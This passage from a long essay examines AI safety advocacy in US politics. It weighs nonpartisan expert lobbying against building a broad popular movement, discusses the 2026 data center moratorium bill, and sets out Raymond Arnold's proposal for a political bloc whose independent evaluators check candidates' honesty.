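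The writer thought it would be stupid to keep AI safety out of politics, since anyone who asks governments for treaties and controls on computing power is already involved in politics. The essay distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, which the mission requires, such as licensing AI developers, from "hobby politics", which is everything else. Opinions about the Middle East, immigration, feminism or housing in San Francisco are hobby politics, and the writer argued that anyone who airs them uses up credibility that belongs to the whole movement. The writer proposed three rules.

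- Safety organisations take no position on anything except AI safety, and endorse no candidates except perhaps on those grounds.
- The more public a person's role in AI safety, the more they keep their other causes to themselves.
- The movement deliberately cultivates champions on both the left and the right.

The writer argued that the third rule is necessary because the appeal "we don't want everyone to die" won't keep an issue nonpartisan if an industry works to associate the issue with one party, as the writer believed had happened with climate change.

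Much of this repeats Yudkowsky's 2007 advice. He told writers to leave out political digs that would drive readers away for no gain, and the essay asks the same of spokespeople. The writer expected them to find this hard, and compared a rationalist ignoring a wrong opinion online to a border collie watching sheep walk by. But Yudkowsky was worried that politics damages people's reasoning, whereas this writer was worried about losing outsiders' trust. The older norm kept most politics off one forum and left members free to argue elsewhere. The essay's rules would allow any amount of argument about AI law, but prominent people would have to be careful even on their own Twitter accounts.

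It isn't always clear which politics the mission requires. The essay counts immigration as a hobby, yet visa rules affect where AI researchers work. One commenter noted that many people in AI safety see their various causes as a single coordination problem. Another gave the example of Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, who posts about almost everything. The commenter found his petty disputes over terminology annoying but had never doubted that he considers climate change an existential threat, and thought that people who spend decades trying to save the world should also spend some time making it worth living in. The essayist replied that each unrelated opinion pushes some people away without helping the cause. Neither had evidence of how audiences react, and a legislator hearing about AI risk for the first time may well be less forgiving than a regular reader.

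### Whether shunning the left fed the AI companies

The asteroid analogy omits the companies that profit from AI, and some of the essay's readers thought the existence of these companies should determine whose side the field takes. One commenter argued that the left had decided years ago that people shouldn't use AI or help build it, and that regulation should suppress it. In the commenter's view, safety-minded people had joined the leading AI companies as "enablers" because they were "allergic to the left", and the companies then raced each other and worked with the US government. The commenter thought these people would have been warier of commercial motives in a left-wing movement.

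The essay's writer disagreed with this description of the left, saying that the left usually saw AI as a scam, which would make it a poor ally for people who think AI will transform the world. The writer also thought that most people at AI companies were fairly apolitical engineers who liked interesting work. The commenter answered that the claim was only about people whom LessWrong had taught to worry about AI, and who went to the companies to work on alignment because they had no left-wing "immune system". The commenter also quoted two left-wing writers to show that some on the left do fear extinction. Another reader thought both were complaining about cultural decline and had mentioned the end of the world only for effect.

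The commenter is right that people who feared AI helped to create the industry. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. We can only guess whether left-wing politics would have kept people who feared AI out of the industry. Large technology companies employ many people with left-wing views, and people who expect others to build powerful AI anyway have a reason to join that has little to do with their politics. The norm against politics may have played a small part, since a forum that discouraged political argument gave its readers little practice at questioning a company's motives.

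The writer's better reply was that Republicans would be in office until at least 2028, and that several of them, including Blackburn, Senator Josh Hawley and the Florida governor Ron DeSantis, had shown concern about AI. Someone who expects extremely powerful AI before 2028 needs Republican support, however well the left understands corporations.

In November 2026 themayadecline (2026), a left-wing organiser and senior adviser at the advocacy group Guardrails Alliance, took the commenter's side. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* drew on the writer's experience managing Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York. The post argued that any law that meaningfully reduces existential risk will also reduce the AI companies' profits, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will be an ally when a strong law is at stake. It added that Anthropic's sale of shares to the public had increased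 the company's incentive to put profit first. Connor Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, made a similar complaint about effective altruists but wanted "humanists" to take the lead.

The argument about profits is convincing for a pause or a ban, which would stop companies from selling their most valuable future products. It is weaker for rules on safety reporting, which cost much less and might be welcome to a careful company if they bind its rivals too. Expert lobbyists mostly work on rules like these, so they can more plausibly treat the companies as possible partners than someone who wants development to stop can. The organiser's post stayed off LessWrong's frontpage.

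### The case for a broad coalition

Expert lobbying has achieved a good deal, including, according to Transformer, parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and of the EU's AI Act. But Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. No large group of voters seems likely to have punished either government for this.

Alex McCoy, a political strategist, wants to supply such voters. He was the founding head of the left coalition at the advocacy group Humans First and, according to his own website, then helped found its successor, Irreplaceable. He argued in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in Transformer, that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another and that organised constituencies will shape the result. If the AI safety community doesn't engage in "capital-P politics", he wrote, "its concerns will be left out". He called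 Leicht's reluctance to build a movement typical of the community's "anti-politics".

McCoy's argument rests partly on money. By April, Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by AI executives and investors, had reported raising more than $75 million. Super PACs are US political committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. McCoy thought that AI safety could never match the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone, and needed allies with power of their own. But by October, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, PACs on the safety side had become a major source of campaign funds.

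He would start with the people AI already affects, such as graduates who can't find work, because they will fight hardest. Protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres address what he calls the "symptoms". He thinks the underlying problem is that unaccountable investors and executives are gathering enormous power, and that people who worry about extinction are describing the same problem from another angle.

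McCoy's account fits the risks from companies cutting corners better than it fits the technical part of the problem. An accountable company or an elected government could still build a machine that nobody knows how to control. Someone who joins the movement to protect their job may be satisfied with a law that protects jobs but does nothing about that danger.

John Sherman, who spent decades in television and video production, thinks people who worry about AI's effects on their daily lives will come to worry about existential risk. He knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*, and now runs the AI Risk Network and GuardRail Now, a non-profit that explains existential risk to the public. That risk is his main concern, but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office,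 a company is building a data centre behind the local school, the parents don't know what their teenager is doing on ChatGPT, and the eldest child wants to leave college to work in construction. Sherman wants their neighbours to talk to them about AI, because he thinks an expert from San Francisco would sound like a stranger speaking another language.

Holly Elmore is executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. She has said that its protests are often very small because people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". This fits Andrew Critch's suspicion that the community attracts people who dislike politics, and is a good reason to recruit outside it. In March 2026, Elmore spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Most were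 men, and some carried signs that only insiders would understand.

Her colleague Felix De Simone described the group as a big tent that welcomes people with any worry about AI if they agree with its proposed solutions. This partly answers Leicht, since a group is harder for other causes to take over if its members must share a demand, even if their reasons for it differ. Rogers likewise thought the climate movement's many factions held together because they shared one overall goal. But admitting people because they agree on a pause strengthens Leicht's other objection, since the group will struggle to ask for something else when the experts change their minds.

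De Simone also wanted the message to stay bipartisan. A reader of Transformer warned that a purely left-wing movement wouldn't influence a right-wing administration, and thought the populist right could be reached through its own priorities, such as the fear of living on government payments with no way to get ahead by hard work. Some alliances do cross party lines. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and PauseAI. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bannon would appear at an event with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic. McCoy calls this kind of politics "bottom versus top". But agreeing on a bill is much harder than signing a list of principles, and none of these alliances had yet gotten a federal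 law passed.

### Distrust on one side, loss of control on the other

Even insiders complain that expert lobbying makes the field insular. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, researchers asked 17 AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, and the most common answers included too much theoretical argument and too little contact with outsiders. Richard Ngo, one of the 17, thought the field relied too heavily on fundraising and private deals. When people seek influence quietly, outsiders can't easily tell whether they want to prevent a catastrophe or just want power, because they would behave the same way in either case. On the left in Washington, "they think EAs are the devil," a former Biden official told Politico.

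Leicht acknowledged a huge gap in knowledge between the small group who think they are on the inside and everyone else, and said he had no solution. This matters for his own plan because, if officials' trust is one of the field's two assets, years of private meetings may use it up even without protests.

Advocates of a movement face the opposite problem, because they can't control who joins or what those people care about. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, an AI-focused foundation, existential risk came last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. McCoy's side can take this as evidence that the cause is too unpopular to advance without allies, while Leicht can take it as a sign of what those allies will drop first when they have to bargain. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* notes that some opponents of the industry even dismiss talk of extinction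 as the industry's own hype.

Heated language can hurt an advocate's career, as it did Sherman's. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired him to run its public engagement, then parted with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips surfaced in which he said people ought to respond to the AI race by going to the companies' labs to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. The center publicly distanced itself from the remark, which is what Leicht would advise a group that depends on its credibility to do.

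On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) reports that in the same month an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre woke to 13 gunshots and a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

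Transformer argued that political organising could make such attacks less likely by giving angry people something else to do. Leicht's supporters could reply that a larger movement includes more people who might turn violent, and that every group close to it will share the blame for any violence. There have been too few incidents to settle this. But the Altman suspect's writings were about extinction, the risk that expert lobbyists most want officials to take seriously, so keeping quiet about jobs and data centres wouldn't have protected those lobbyists from being associated with the attack.

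### A bill to stop building data centres

On 25 March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that tests both plans. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive law on AI, according to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026). The announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called this a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". The first finding in the draft text, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), cites expert warnings of catastrophe.

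People disagreed about how much the bill had to do with catastrophe. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* criticises the proposal but accepts that Sanders is sincere about AI safety, and notes that he wrote to Ronald Reagan in 1982 to warn that nuclear weapons could destroy all life. When a reader objected that the bill itself began with existential risk and job losses, the critic replied in Asterisk that the public message had led with electricity costs, the environment and jobs.

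An expert lobbyist who follows Leicht would oppose the bill openly. The week after the announcement, Leicht predicted in *Press Play To Continue* that the bill would fail and do damage in the process. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and he doubted that the populist left and right could supply them. Hawley had expressed sympathy, but earlier agreements between the two camps, for example on capping credit card interest, had achieved little. Leicht expected moderates to attack the bill to show that they weren't against technology, and noted that Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman had already called the idea "idiocy" and "China First".

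He thought passing the bill could be even worse. Groups worried about jobs or the environment have more supporters than groups worried about extinction, so in the final bargaining, negotiators might keep the construction ban but drop limits on chip exports or on AI development inside companies. Without an international treaty, money, chips and researchers would move to other countries, possibly beyond the reach of any democracy. Politicians facing an election won't wait for a treaty, because it takes far longer to negotiate than a US bill takes to pass.

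Leicht proposed that the field work in three steps instead. Governments would first require safety reports and protect whistleblowers, while building enough expertise to use what they learn. Independent assessors would then check whether companies keep their promises. Once the assessors found particular failures, legislators would write narrow laws to fix them. He thought this could happen within months to years.

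Leicht argued that even people who care only about catastrophe should accept his case. But the case depends on his belief that AI development is going fairly well, with several competing companies, most of the supply chain in democracies, and shortages of computing power that slow progress. If the present course is likely to end in disaster within a few years, a delay that moves some development abroad may be better than no delay, and a plan that leaves the strongest laws for last may finish too late.

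A LessWrong member who shared the fear of extinction still opposed the bill. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that existing data centres would keep running and companies would shift money into research and energy supply, so a year's freeze might delay the most advanced AI by only a few months. The member also worried that the public would link AI safety to exaggerated claims about data centres' water use. The member's ideal result was for the bill to make a pause respectable to discuss and then fail, but the member conceded that even a short delay might help if it left important decisions to a more competent president.

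The bill is load-bearing by the test in the "second cause" essay, because it would limit the computing power available for AI. A spokesperson could support or oppose it on those grounds, but would not comment on the cost of electricity.

A movement organiser would begin with people's electricity bills. According to Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), a moratorium was the most immediate demand in local protests from El Paso to rural Michigan, and the protesters included homeowners, teenagers and conservative farmers. Following Sherman's advice, an organiser would go to a zoning meeting, take people's complaints seriously and then talk about who controls AI and how dangerous it could become. The organiser needn't think a moratorium is good policy. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* says it isn't, but that parts of one would be tolerable if it strengthened the opposition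 to AI and gave the writer a stake in that opposition.

This plan creates a problem of honesty. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that people who correct others' worries about data centres do AI safety more harm than good, because they sound like experts scolding the uneducated. A campaigner can probably keep quiet about someone's exaggerated fear of water shortages without being dishonest, but repeating the claim to please a crowd would be dishonest. An organiser who speaks at these meetings every week will also eventually have to answer a direct question about water.

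The protests weaken one of Leicht's objections. He opposed *building* a movement largely because opponents could call it astroturf, but residents were fighting data centres for their own reasons. The founder of a group called Sapiens First made this point in *A political movement will save us from extinction*, arguing that the populist movement is happening regardless, so the question is whether AI safety advocates can use it. But Leicht's warning about losing control applies more strongly here, since people who join someone else's movement have even less say over its demands.

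The opposition was also large and crossed party lines. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion stalled or were blocked in the first three months of 2026. It also cited a survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans and 44% of moderate Republicans opposed data centres in their area. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* supports a moratorium but warns that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez could split these local alliances by presenting it in partisan terms.

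By July, events had gone partly against Leicht's forecast. Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, announced the first statewide moratorium on permits for new large data centres. Weigel (2026), in *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC*, took this as a sign that the backlash was approaching the Democratic mainstream. At least one prominent politician outside the populist left had adopted a milder version of the idea that Leicht expected moderates to condemn. But the Republican governors of Montana, Wyoming and Missouri instead joined a pledge, brokered by the White House, that developers would pay their fair share of energy, water and grid costs, as Salo (2026) also describes in *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge*. The pledge addresses residents' complaints without making AI any safer, and Leicht had expected existential risk to drop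 out of the debate in this way.

In an interview that summer, ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, Leicht predicted that politicians would stay fairly quiet about AI until after the midterm elections and then feel in 2027 that they had to act. He expected unemployment to become a major issue even if few people had lost their jobs to AI. McCoy also expects Congress to act, and he wants organised workers there when it does. Leicht's experts would have to persuade legislators to deal with catastrophic risk while voters were asking about jobs.

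## The proposal for a political bloc that checks its own honesty

Lobbyists and organisers need politicians who will vote for AI laws, and their donors have to decide which candidates to trust. In December 2025 Raymond Arnold, the LessWrong moderator who had described how people reduced the 2007 essay to its title, suggested a way to decide in *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* ("Epistemics" is the community's word for how people form and test beliefs.) Arnold accepted the 2007 essay's warning and listed it among the reasons the project would be hard. He thought the obvious ways of building a political bloc would destroy what was good about the rationalist community. But he wanted governments to stop anyone from building dangerously powerful AI, and that would require many people to act in lockstep, which rationalists hate doing.

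He wanted a bloc whose members would notice when it was going wrong and say so, because a bloc could win elections and still fail. It could create a regulator whose staff mostly hand out favours, or one full of trusted experts who are wrong about which controls work. It could set up a good system that can't adapt twenty years later, or form an alliance that passes a law only superficially like the right one. It could also refuse to compromise and pass nothing. Like Richard Ngo, he took the environmentalists who opposed nuclear power as a warning.

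### Two donations

Arnold gave money to Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022, and felt "kinda skeezy" about it. He disliked the reasoning that had reached him, roughly that Flynn was an effective altruist and so it would be good to have him in office, though he had nothing against Flynn himself. Money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was then plentiful in the movement, and Arnold heard people remark that anyone could get some by claiming to care about the right causes. A public appeal at the time, *The best $5,800 I've ever donated (to pandemic prevention)*, recommended Flynn as the first person ever to run for Congress on a platform of preventing pandemics. Donors can learn from a platform what a candidate promises, but not whether the candidate will keep the promise when doing so becomes difficult.

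Arnold was fairly confident when he gave $7,000 in 2025 to Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for the US House. He didn't trust the people recommending Bores to notice if he were a sociopath. But Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, and got it through the legislature, so Arnold had some evidence that didn't depend on the recommenders' judgement.

Eric Neyman, who had written about political donations for several years, described that evidence in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, posted in October 2025. The bill required developers who spend more than $100 million on training a model to follow a safety plan, report safety incidents to the state, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning roughly a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. In New York, a bill gets a vote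 only if the legislature's leaders schedule one. Technology lobbyists were implicitly threatening to spend money against anyone who helped this bill, and according to Neyman, Bores used a lot of political capital to get the vote. A politician who only wanted credit for caring about AI could have sponsored the bill without pushing for a vote.

Arnold acknowledged that Bores might still betray his principles later. The record showed only that Bores had once been willing to act on them.

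Donors to charity can often avoid such judgements by giving to a fund whose staff research the options. Jeff Kaufman pointed out in *Coming Around To Political Donations* (2026) that campaign-finance rules prevent this for candidates. In 2026 one person could give a candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election. Raising $1 million directly for a candidate therefore took at least 143 people, each of whom had to research the candidate or trust somebody's recommendation.

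### How campaigners mislead their own side

Much of politics depends on what Arnold calls mutual reputation alliances, in which people recommend one another and keep quiet about one another's faults. They rarely agree to this openly, and nobody has to lie, so the damage is hard to see. Suppose a donor asks three of a candidate's former colleagues about her and all three praise her. If each hopes for a job in her office, the donor learns very little from the second and third conversations.

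People in these alliances also have the information that donors most need. Votes are public, but whether a politician will keep a promise after circumstances change depends on details of character that only close colleagues see. Many of those colleagues want to protect the politician, and others are afraid to speak because a vindictive official can damage a critic's career or threaten to sue for libel. Arnold expected people to share damaging information only if nobody could trace it to them.

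Donors have their own reasons for caution, because large political donations are public. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (October 2025) discusses the worry that giving to one party's candidates makes it harder to work in the other party's administration. Neyman's best guess was that the Trump administration was holding donations against applicants for at least some jobs. He thought a $250 donation wasn't worth the risk for most AI policy researchers who hadn't given to Democrats in the last few years.

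Campaigners also keep some things secret, because rivals who learn of a fundraising plan early can work against it. Arnold said that over the previous year he had known of several efforts to coordinate hundreds of donors, mostly through shared Google documents and private messages to thousands of people. These efforts had raised a lot of money. But few critics see an argument that circulates quietly among likely supporters. Neyman tried to correct for this by asking readers to send him arguments against donating, since he suspected that people were more reluctant to share those. He also estimated that Bores was two or three times as good as the next-best political opportunity, but readers couldn't check the comparison because he said most of the other opportunities were too sensitive to discuss.

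Political money also attracts grifters. Candidates will express concern about AI if they know a bloc rewards it, and if they know the bloc also screens for corruption, they and the people raising money for them will learn to sound incorruptible.

Arnold feared that misleading claims would then spread from campaigners to everyone else. Campaigners who have persuaded an insider to talk don't want the insider to regret it, so they put some pressure on others not to question the story. Kaufman's essay later brought out a small example of political work shaping what the community read. He recalled a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggesting that small donors could do a lot of good by giving to campaigns, and a later one making the case for Flynn. Rachel Shu, who wrote the first post, commented in June 2026 that it had been "essentially fluffing" for the second and that she had published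 it as part of a coordinated political strategy. Her argument may still have been correct, but readers who thought two people had independently become interested in campaign donations were mistaken.

Arnold added that people easily deceive themselves about why they want power. He mentioned that Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had distinguished conditional from unconditional power in conversation, and had argued that there are ways to gain conditional power with less compromise. Arnold doesn't define the terms, but conditional power is presumably power that people grant for a particular purpose and can withdraw. Donors who offer to support any candidate who backs a certain bill have influence over that bill without having to defend the candidate's character, whereas a bloc that helps its friends into office and trusts them to do good there has to stay friends with them. Arnold's proposal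 is mostly about gaining unconditional power.

A single campaign can do only limited harm to its supporters' judgement, because they go back to other work afterwards. Arnold wanted a lasting bloc, which would have years to make enemies and form bad habits.

### Evaluators who don't campaign

Arnold's main remedy is to have different people evaluate candidates and campaign for them. Campaigners persuade large numbers of people to donate and vote, which often takes a more partisan frame of mind. Evaluators, whom he calls watchdogs, find out whether a candidate deserves the support. Few people are good at both. He wanted campaigners to be more careful than usual, but thought the bloc could work even if they weren't perfectly objective, as long as donors paid attention to the evaluators.

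While a campaign was still keeping quiet, evaluators would research the candidate and share their findings privately. They would publish reviews afterwards so that anyone could see how well their judgements had held up. Arnold wanted them to separate observations, such as "she voted against her party's leaders", from inferences, such as "she will stand up to the AI companies". They would also report on each cause separately, so that someone who cared about AI safety but not veganism could tell which candidates to support. Some evaluators would watch the bloc itself, in case a series of small compromises turned it into an ordinary political bloc "with the word 'epistemics/integrity' taped to the front door."

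In an earlier draft, Arnold compared this to GiveWell, the charity evaluator. He dropped the comparison because GiveWell is an organisation, and people in an organisation share a reputation. If one of them criticises a senator, the others may lose the senator's cooperation, so they have a reason to discourage such criticism. Arnold understood that this had been a problem at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes. Independent evaluators could still promise their sources confidentiality, but one evaluator's promises wouldn't bind the others.

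Evaluators would look for signals that are hard to fake. They would give more weight to public commitments than to a private "I believe in AI safety", because a candidate who has made many public commitments has more to lose by breaking them. Arnold held the heads of PACs to a higher standard, and wanted them to set up incentives that would make it hard for them to abandon their own principles. His example was OpenAI's non-profit governance, which he thought had at least made betrayal difficult and delayed it for years.

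One commenter doubted that breaking promises hurts politicians much. Arnold replied that public commitments were harder to fake, though not impossible, and that politicians' reluctance to say on record that AI could cause extinction suggested they expected consequences. Another commenter cited Britain's Liberal Democrats, who pledged in 2010 to vote against higher university tuition fees, then joined a coalition government that tripled them. The party fell from 57 seats to 8 at the next election, though the commenter noted that voters may also have been punishing it for the government's spending cuts.

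Arnold also suggested prediction markets on whether politicians will keep particular promises. In these markets, people bet on an outcome, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. An evaluator who repeatedly predicted well would earn some trust when reporting private information that others couldn't check.

### A candidate who says the right words

Suppose a lawyer called Lee, who has never held office, is running for an open House seat. At a private dinner she tells AI researchers that advanced AI could kill everyone and promises to make it her priority. Arnold sorted his checks into three tiers, and an evaluator could apply them to Lee as follows.

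| Tier | What Arnold would look for | What the evaluator finds |
|---|---|---|
| Top | A politically costly decision made on principle; no history of sociopathic behaviour; a useful bill passed | No votes and no bills; two former colleagues say she is reliable |
| Middle | A public statement that she wants to pass a bill on existential risk or something related; a reputation for talking sense | She has said so only in private, and few people have heard of her |
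| Minimum | Sensible private conversations, ideally with someone vouching for her who has spotted impostors before; general fitness for the office | She talks sense and seems qualified; a friend of hers vouches for her but has no such experience |

Lee meets the minimum only if the evaluator overlooks the weak reference. The evaluator could next ask her to promise publicly to introduce a specific bill within a year of taking office.

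How much donors could learn from that promise depends on how many insincere candidates would also make it. Suppose that 30 out of every 100 candidates like Lee are sincere. All 100 say the right words at dinner, so donors can't use the dinner to tell who is sincere. If 24 of the sincere candidates and 14 of the other 70 make the public promise, then 24 of the 38 who make it are sincere, or 63%. But if voters rarely punish broken promises, perhaps 42 of the insincere candidates will make it too. Then 24 of the 66 are sincere, or 36%, only slightly more than the 30% donors started with.

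If Lee makes the promise, she meets one of the two middle-tier tests, and people can bet on whether she will introduce the bill if she wins. The evaluator would list her promise and the colleagues' testimony as observations, estimate her sincerity separately, and note that nobody has seen her take a political risk. A donor might still reasonably support her, but the case for her would be much weaker than the one Arnold had for Bores. The checks favour people who have already held office. Kaufman had also come to prefer such candidates, but because he had learned from Flynn's defeat to look for evidence that a candidate appeals to voters.

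### Keeping LessWrong out of it

Some LessWrong members wanted a culture in which people could publicly support a project without so much criticism. Arnold thought they might need another forum or tool for that. He didn't want LessWrong to become synonymous with a political agenda, because people need somewhere to evaluate a campaign without having to join it first.

Arnold was happy with posts arguing that a candidate would do good or harm. But he was wary of a post that collected statements of support for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book on AI by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and of one declaring that fraud in the service of effective altruism was unacceptable. Someone can agree with both posts and still see that they pressure readers to take a position, whatever reasons they also give. He borrowed an example from John Wentworth, another member. Asking who is to blame for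 something starts a fight over status, but people can calmly discuss what incentives blaming someone would create.

Arnold wrote that posts trying to change what people may acceptably say on LessWrong were "NOT fine". A commenter replied that members must be able to argue for new norms. Arnold agreed that he had put it too strongly, and later objected instead to shaming people without arguments, making it hard for them to argue back, and giving a false impression of consensus. Members could still publish rallying posts, but these would not appear on the frontpage. He was speaking for himself and had not cleared the proposal with the rest of the site's staff.

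LessWrong's staff had recently run into this problem. In 2025 they redesigned the homepage to advertise Yudkowsky and Soares's book before it came out. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman complained that this looked like an official endorsement and said he valued the site as neutral ground. Habryka answered that the site often promoted work with strong opinions, and team members said they would do the same for an equally good book they disagreed with. Someone who had worked on the design accepted part of Neyman's complaint but thought the subject was important enough to justify the redesign anyway. Arnold's evaluators would have to watch for decisions like this, which well-meaning people make for a good cause.

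### Who checks the evaluators

One commenter asked who would check the evaluators, and argued that no system of checks can replace shared values and some trust in experts. Arnold answered that readers would spot-check the published reviews, that almost anyone could become an evaluator, and that the system only had to be good enough to justify many more political donations.

This answer works for public facts such as votes, which readers can look up. It works much less well for the private testimony that Arnold considered so important, because readers can't question an anonymous former aide. Ian Turner made a similar point in reply to Kaufman. Turner trusted GiveWell because he had examined its reasoning and could check its critics' claims. He argued that political evaluators can't be that open, and he didn't see how an outsider could validate Neyman's work. If an evaluator attracted many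 followers, political operatives would target that person too.

Track records would help, but they would build up slowly. Suppose an evaluator predicts whether each of ten candidates will keep a promise, and four of them win. Only those four get the chance to keep it, perhaps years later. Someone who guessed by tossing a coin would have a 31% chance of being right about at least three of the four.

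Another commenter wanted written standards that were separate from any judgement of a politician's character, so that politicians could decide the standards weren't worth meeting and still stay on friendly terms with the bloc. Arnold suspected that evaluators would have to judge character anyway, and that this would be hard to turn into rules. That may be realistic, but it leaves readers with less to check.

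Arnold was more worried about a suggestion to create something like PolitiFact, which rates politicians' statements and tracks presidents' promises. He had the impression that PolitiFact had started out fairly neutral and become partisan. He thought a similar group would tend to grow into an organisation and start telling its audience what they wanted to hear, though the danger might be smaller if it only compared candidates whom donors already found plausible. Legislative records are also hard to score. A commenter pointed out that a member of the minority party may pass no bills but still change what colleagues are willing to support.

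Some members might have incompatible goals even if all of them were honest. A commenter argued that one faction's idea of a good future with AI could be another's idea of a disaster, so they might not agree even on the terms of a pause. As a warning, the commenter cited the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that split after a large donor gave it an ultimatum on immigration. In the commenter's account, the winning side then turned it into a broadly left-wing organisation, which hurt environmentalism among conservatives. The commenter also asked Democrats who liked Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind two AI safety bills, to imagine funding his Republican counterpart. Reporting on each cause separately would help donors choose, but the bloc would still have to decide what to do about a candidate who was excellent on AI and intolerable to half its members on everything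 else.

Arnold had no firm answer to libel suits. He wondered whether a market could avoid them by asking about an opinion, such as whether he would think in five years that a candidate had broken a promise. US law protects opinions, but not those that imply false facts, and a judgement based on secret testimony might well imply them. A legal defence fund would also make the bloc more attractive to sue. A commenter suggested that a separate organisation hold the fund, rather than the one making the accusations. Arnold liked the idea of many individuals and tiny organisations, backed by a few committed donors, but said evaluators would still need courage.

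### What donors built in 2026

Donors made much more progress on the fundraising than on the checks. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 campaign donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Bores and Wiener received the most.

Neyman's working group is the closest thing to Arnold's evaluators. He was already forming it in autumn 2025, before Arnold published his proposal, and it ranks political donations by how much they should improve the long-term future. Kaufman gave to several candidates recommended by some combination of the group and other advisers. But Neyman also campaigned, and in his October post he asked people to donate that day and gave them a link. When *Coming Around To Political Donations* appeared on LessWrong, a reader asked why the form for receiving recommendations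 requested a phone number and a professional reference. Such vetting may keep out rivals, but it also excludes some people who might find mistakes.

Neyman publicly revisited his advice in April 2026, writing that he had wrongly expected Bores to say little about AI during the campaign. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported, so nobody will learn from this race whether he would have kept his promises in Congress.

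Other political groups on the AI safety side were less open. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises them for hiding some donors. *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*, also from Transformer, describes how the group Public First supported a candidate in Colorado. Hiding who is paying goes well beyond the early discretion that Arnold accepted, and it keeps information from voters as well as from rivals.

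A few individuals did some of the evaluators' work. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* introduced a site that tracks the money of 25 federal candidates and seven networks of PACs, but not their promises. *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)* (2026), a blog post, advised eligible readers to give directly to political candidates. Tom Smith, who had distrusted the poorly documented models behind such advice, did his own research and volunteered for Bores.

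Nobody seems to have built the full system, with independent evaluators who publish reviews after each campaign and markets on whether politicians keep their word. The site Manifold had a market on Bores, but it was on whether he would win his race, and it put his chance at 42%. Markets on promises would need a way to settle questions as vague as whether a politician has betrayed a principle. In August 2026 Arnold, posting as Raemon, suggested using "Community Notes" to resolve vague predictions.

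## Does political content make people reason worse?

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay offered an evolutionary explanation and cited no experiments. Psychologists and political scientists have run many, and these bear on three claims that people tend to conflate when they repeat the slogan, though each could be true without the others. The first is that people make more mistakes about political material than about equally difficult material on other subjects. The second is stronger: that intelligence doesn't protect against this, and that the best reasoners are the most biased because they are better at defending what they want to believe. People who use the slogan also tend to assume the third, that the cause is an evolved loyalty to one's group.

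### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known evidence that skilled reasoners are more biased comes from an experiment in the spring of 2013. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, 2017) tested 1,111 American adults on numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then gave each of them one problem. Some participants read about a trial of a new skin-rash cream. One version gave the results below. Participants did not see the last column, which shows the calculation they had to do for themselves.

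| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 ÷ 298 = 75% |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 | 107 ÷ 128 = 84% |

The patients who used the cream did worse than those who didn't. Many people conclude that the cream works because 223 is larger than 75, but this ignores the untreated patients. Others compare 223 with 107 and forget that more than twice as many patients used the cream. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. In a second version, they swapped the two column headings, so the right answer was that the cream helps.

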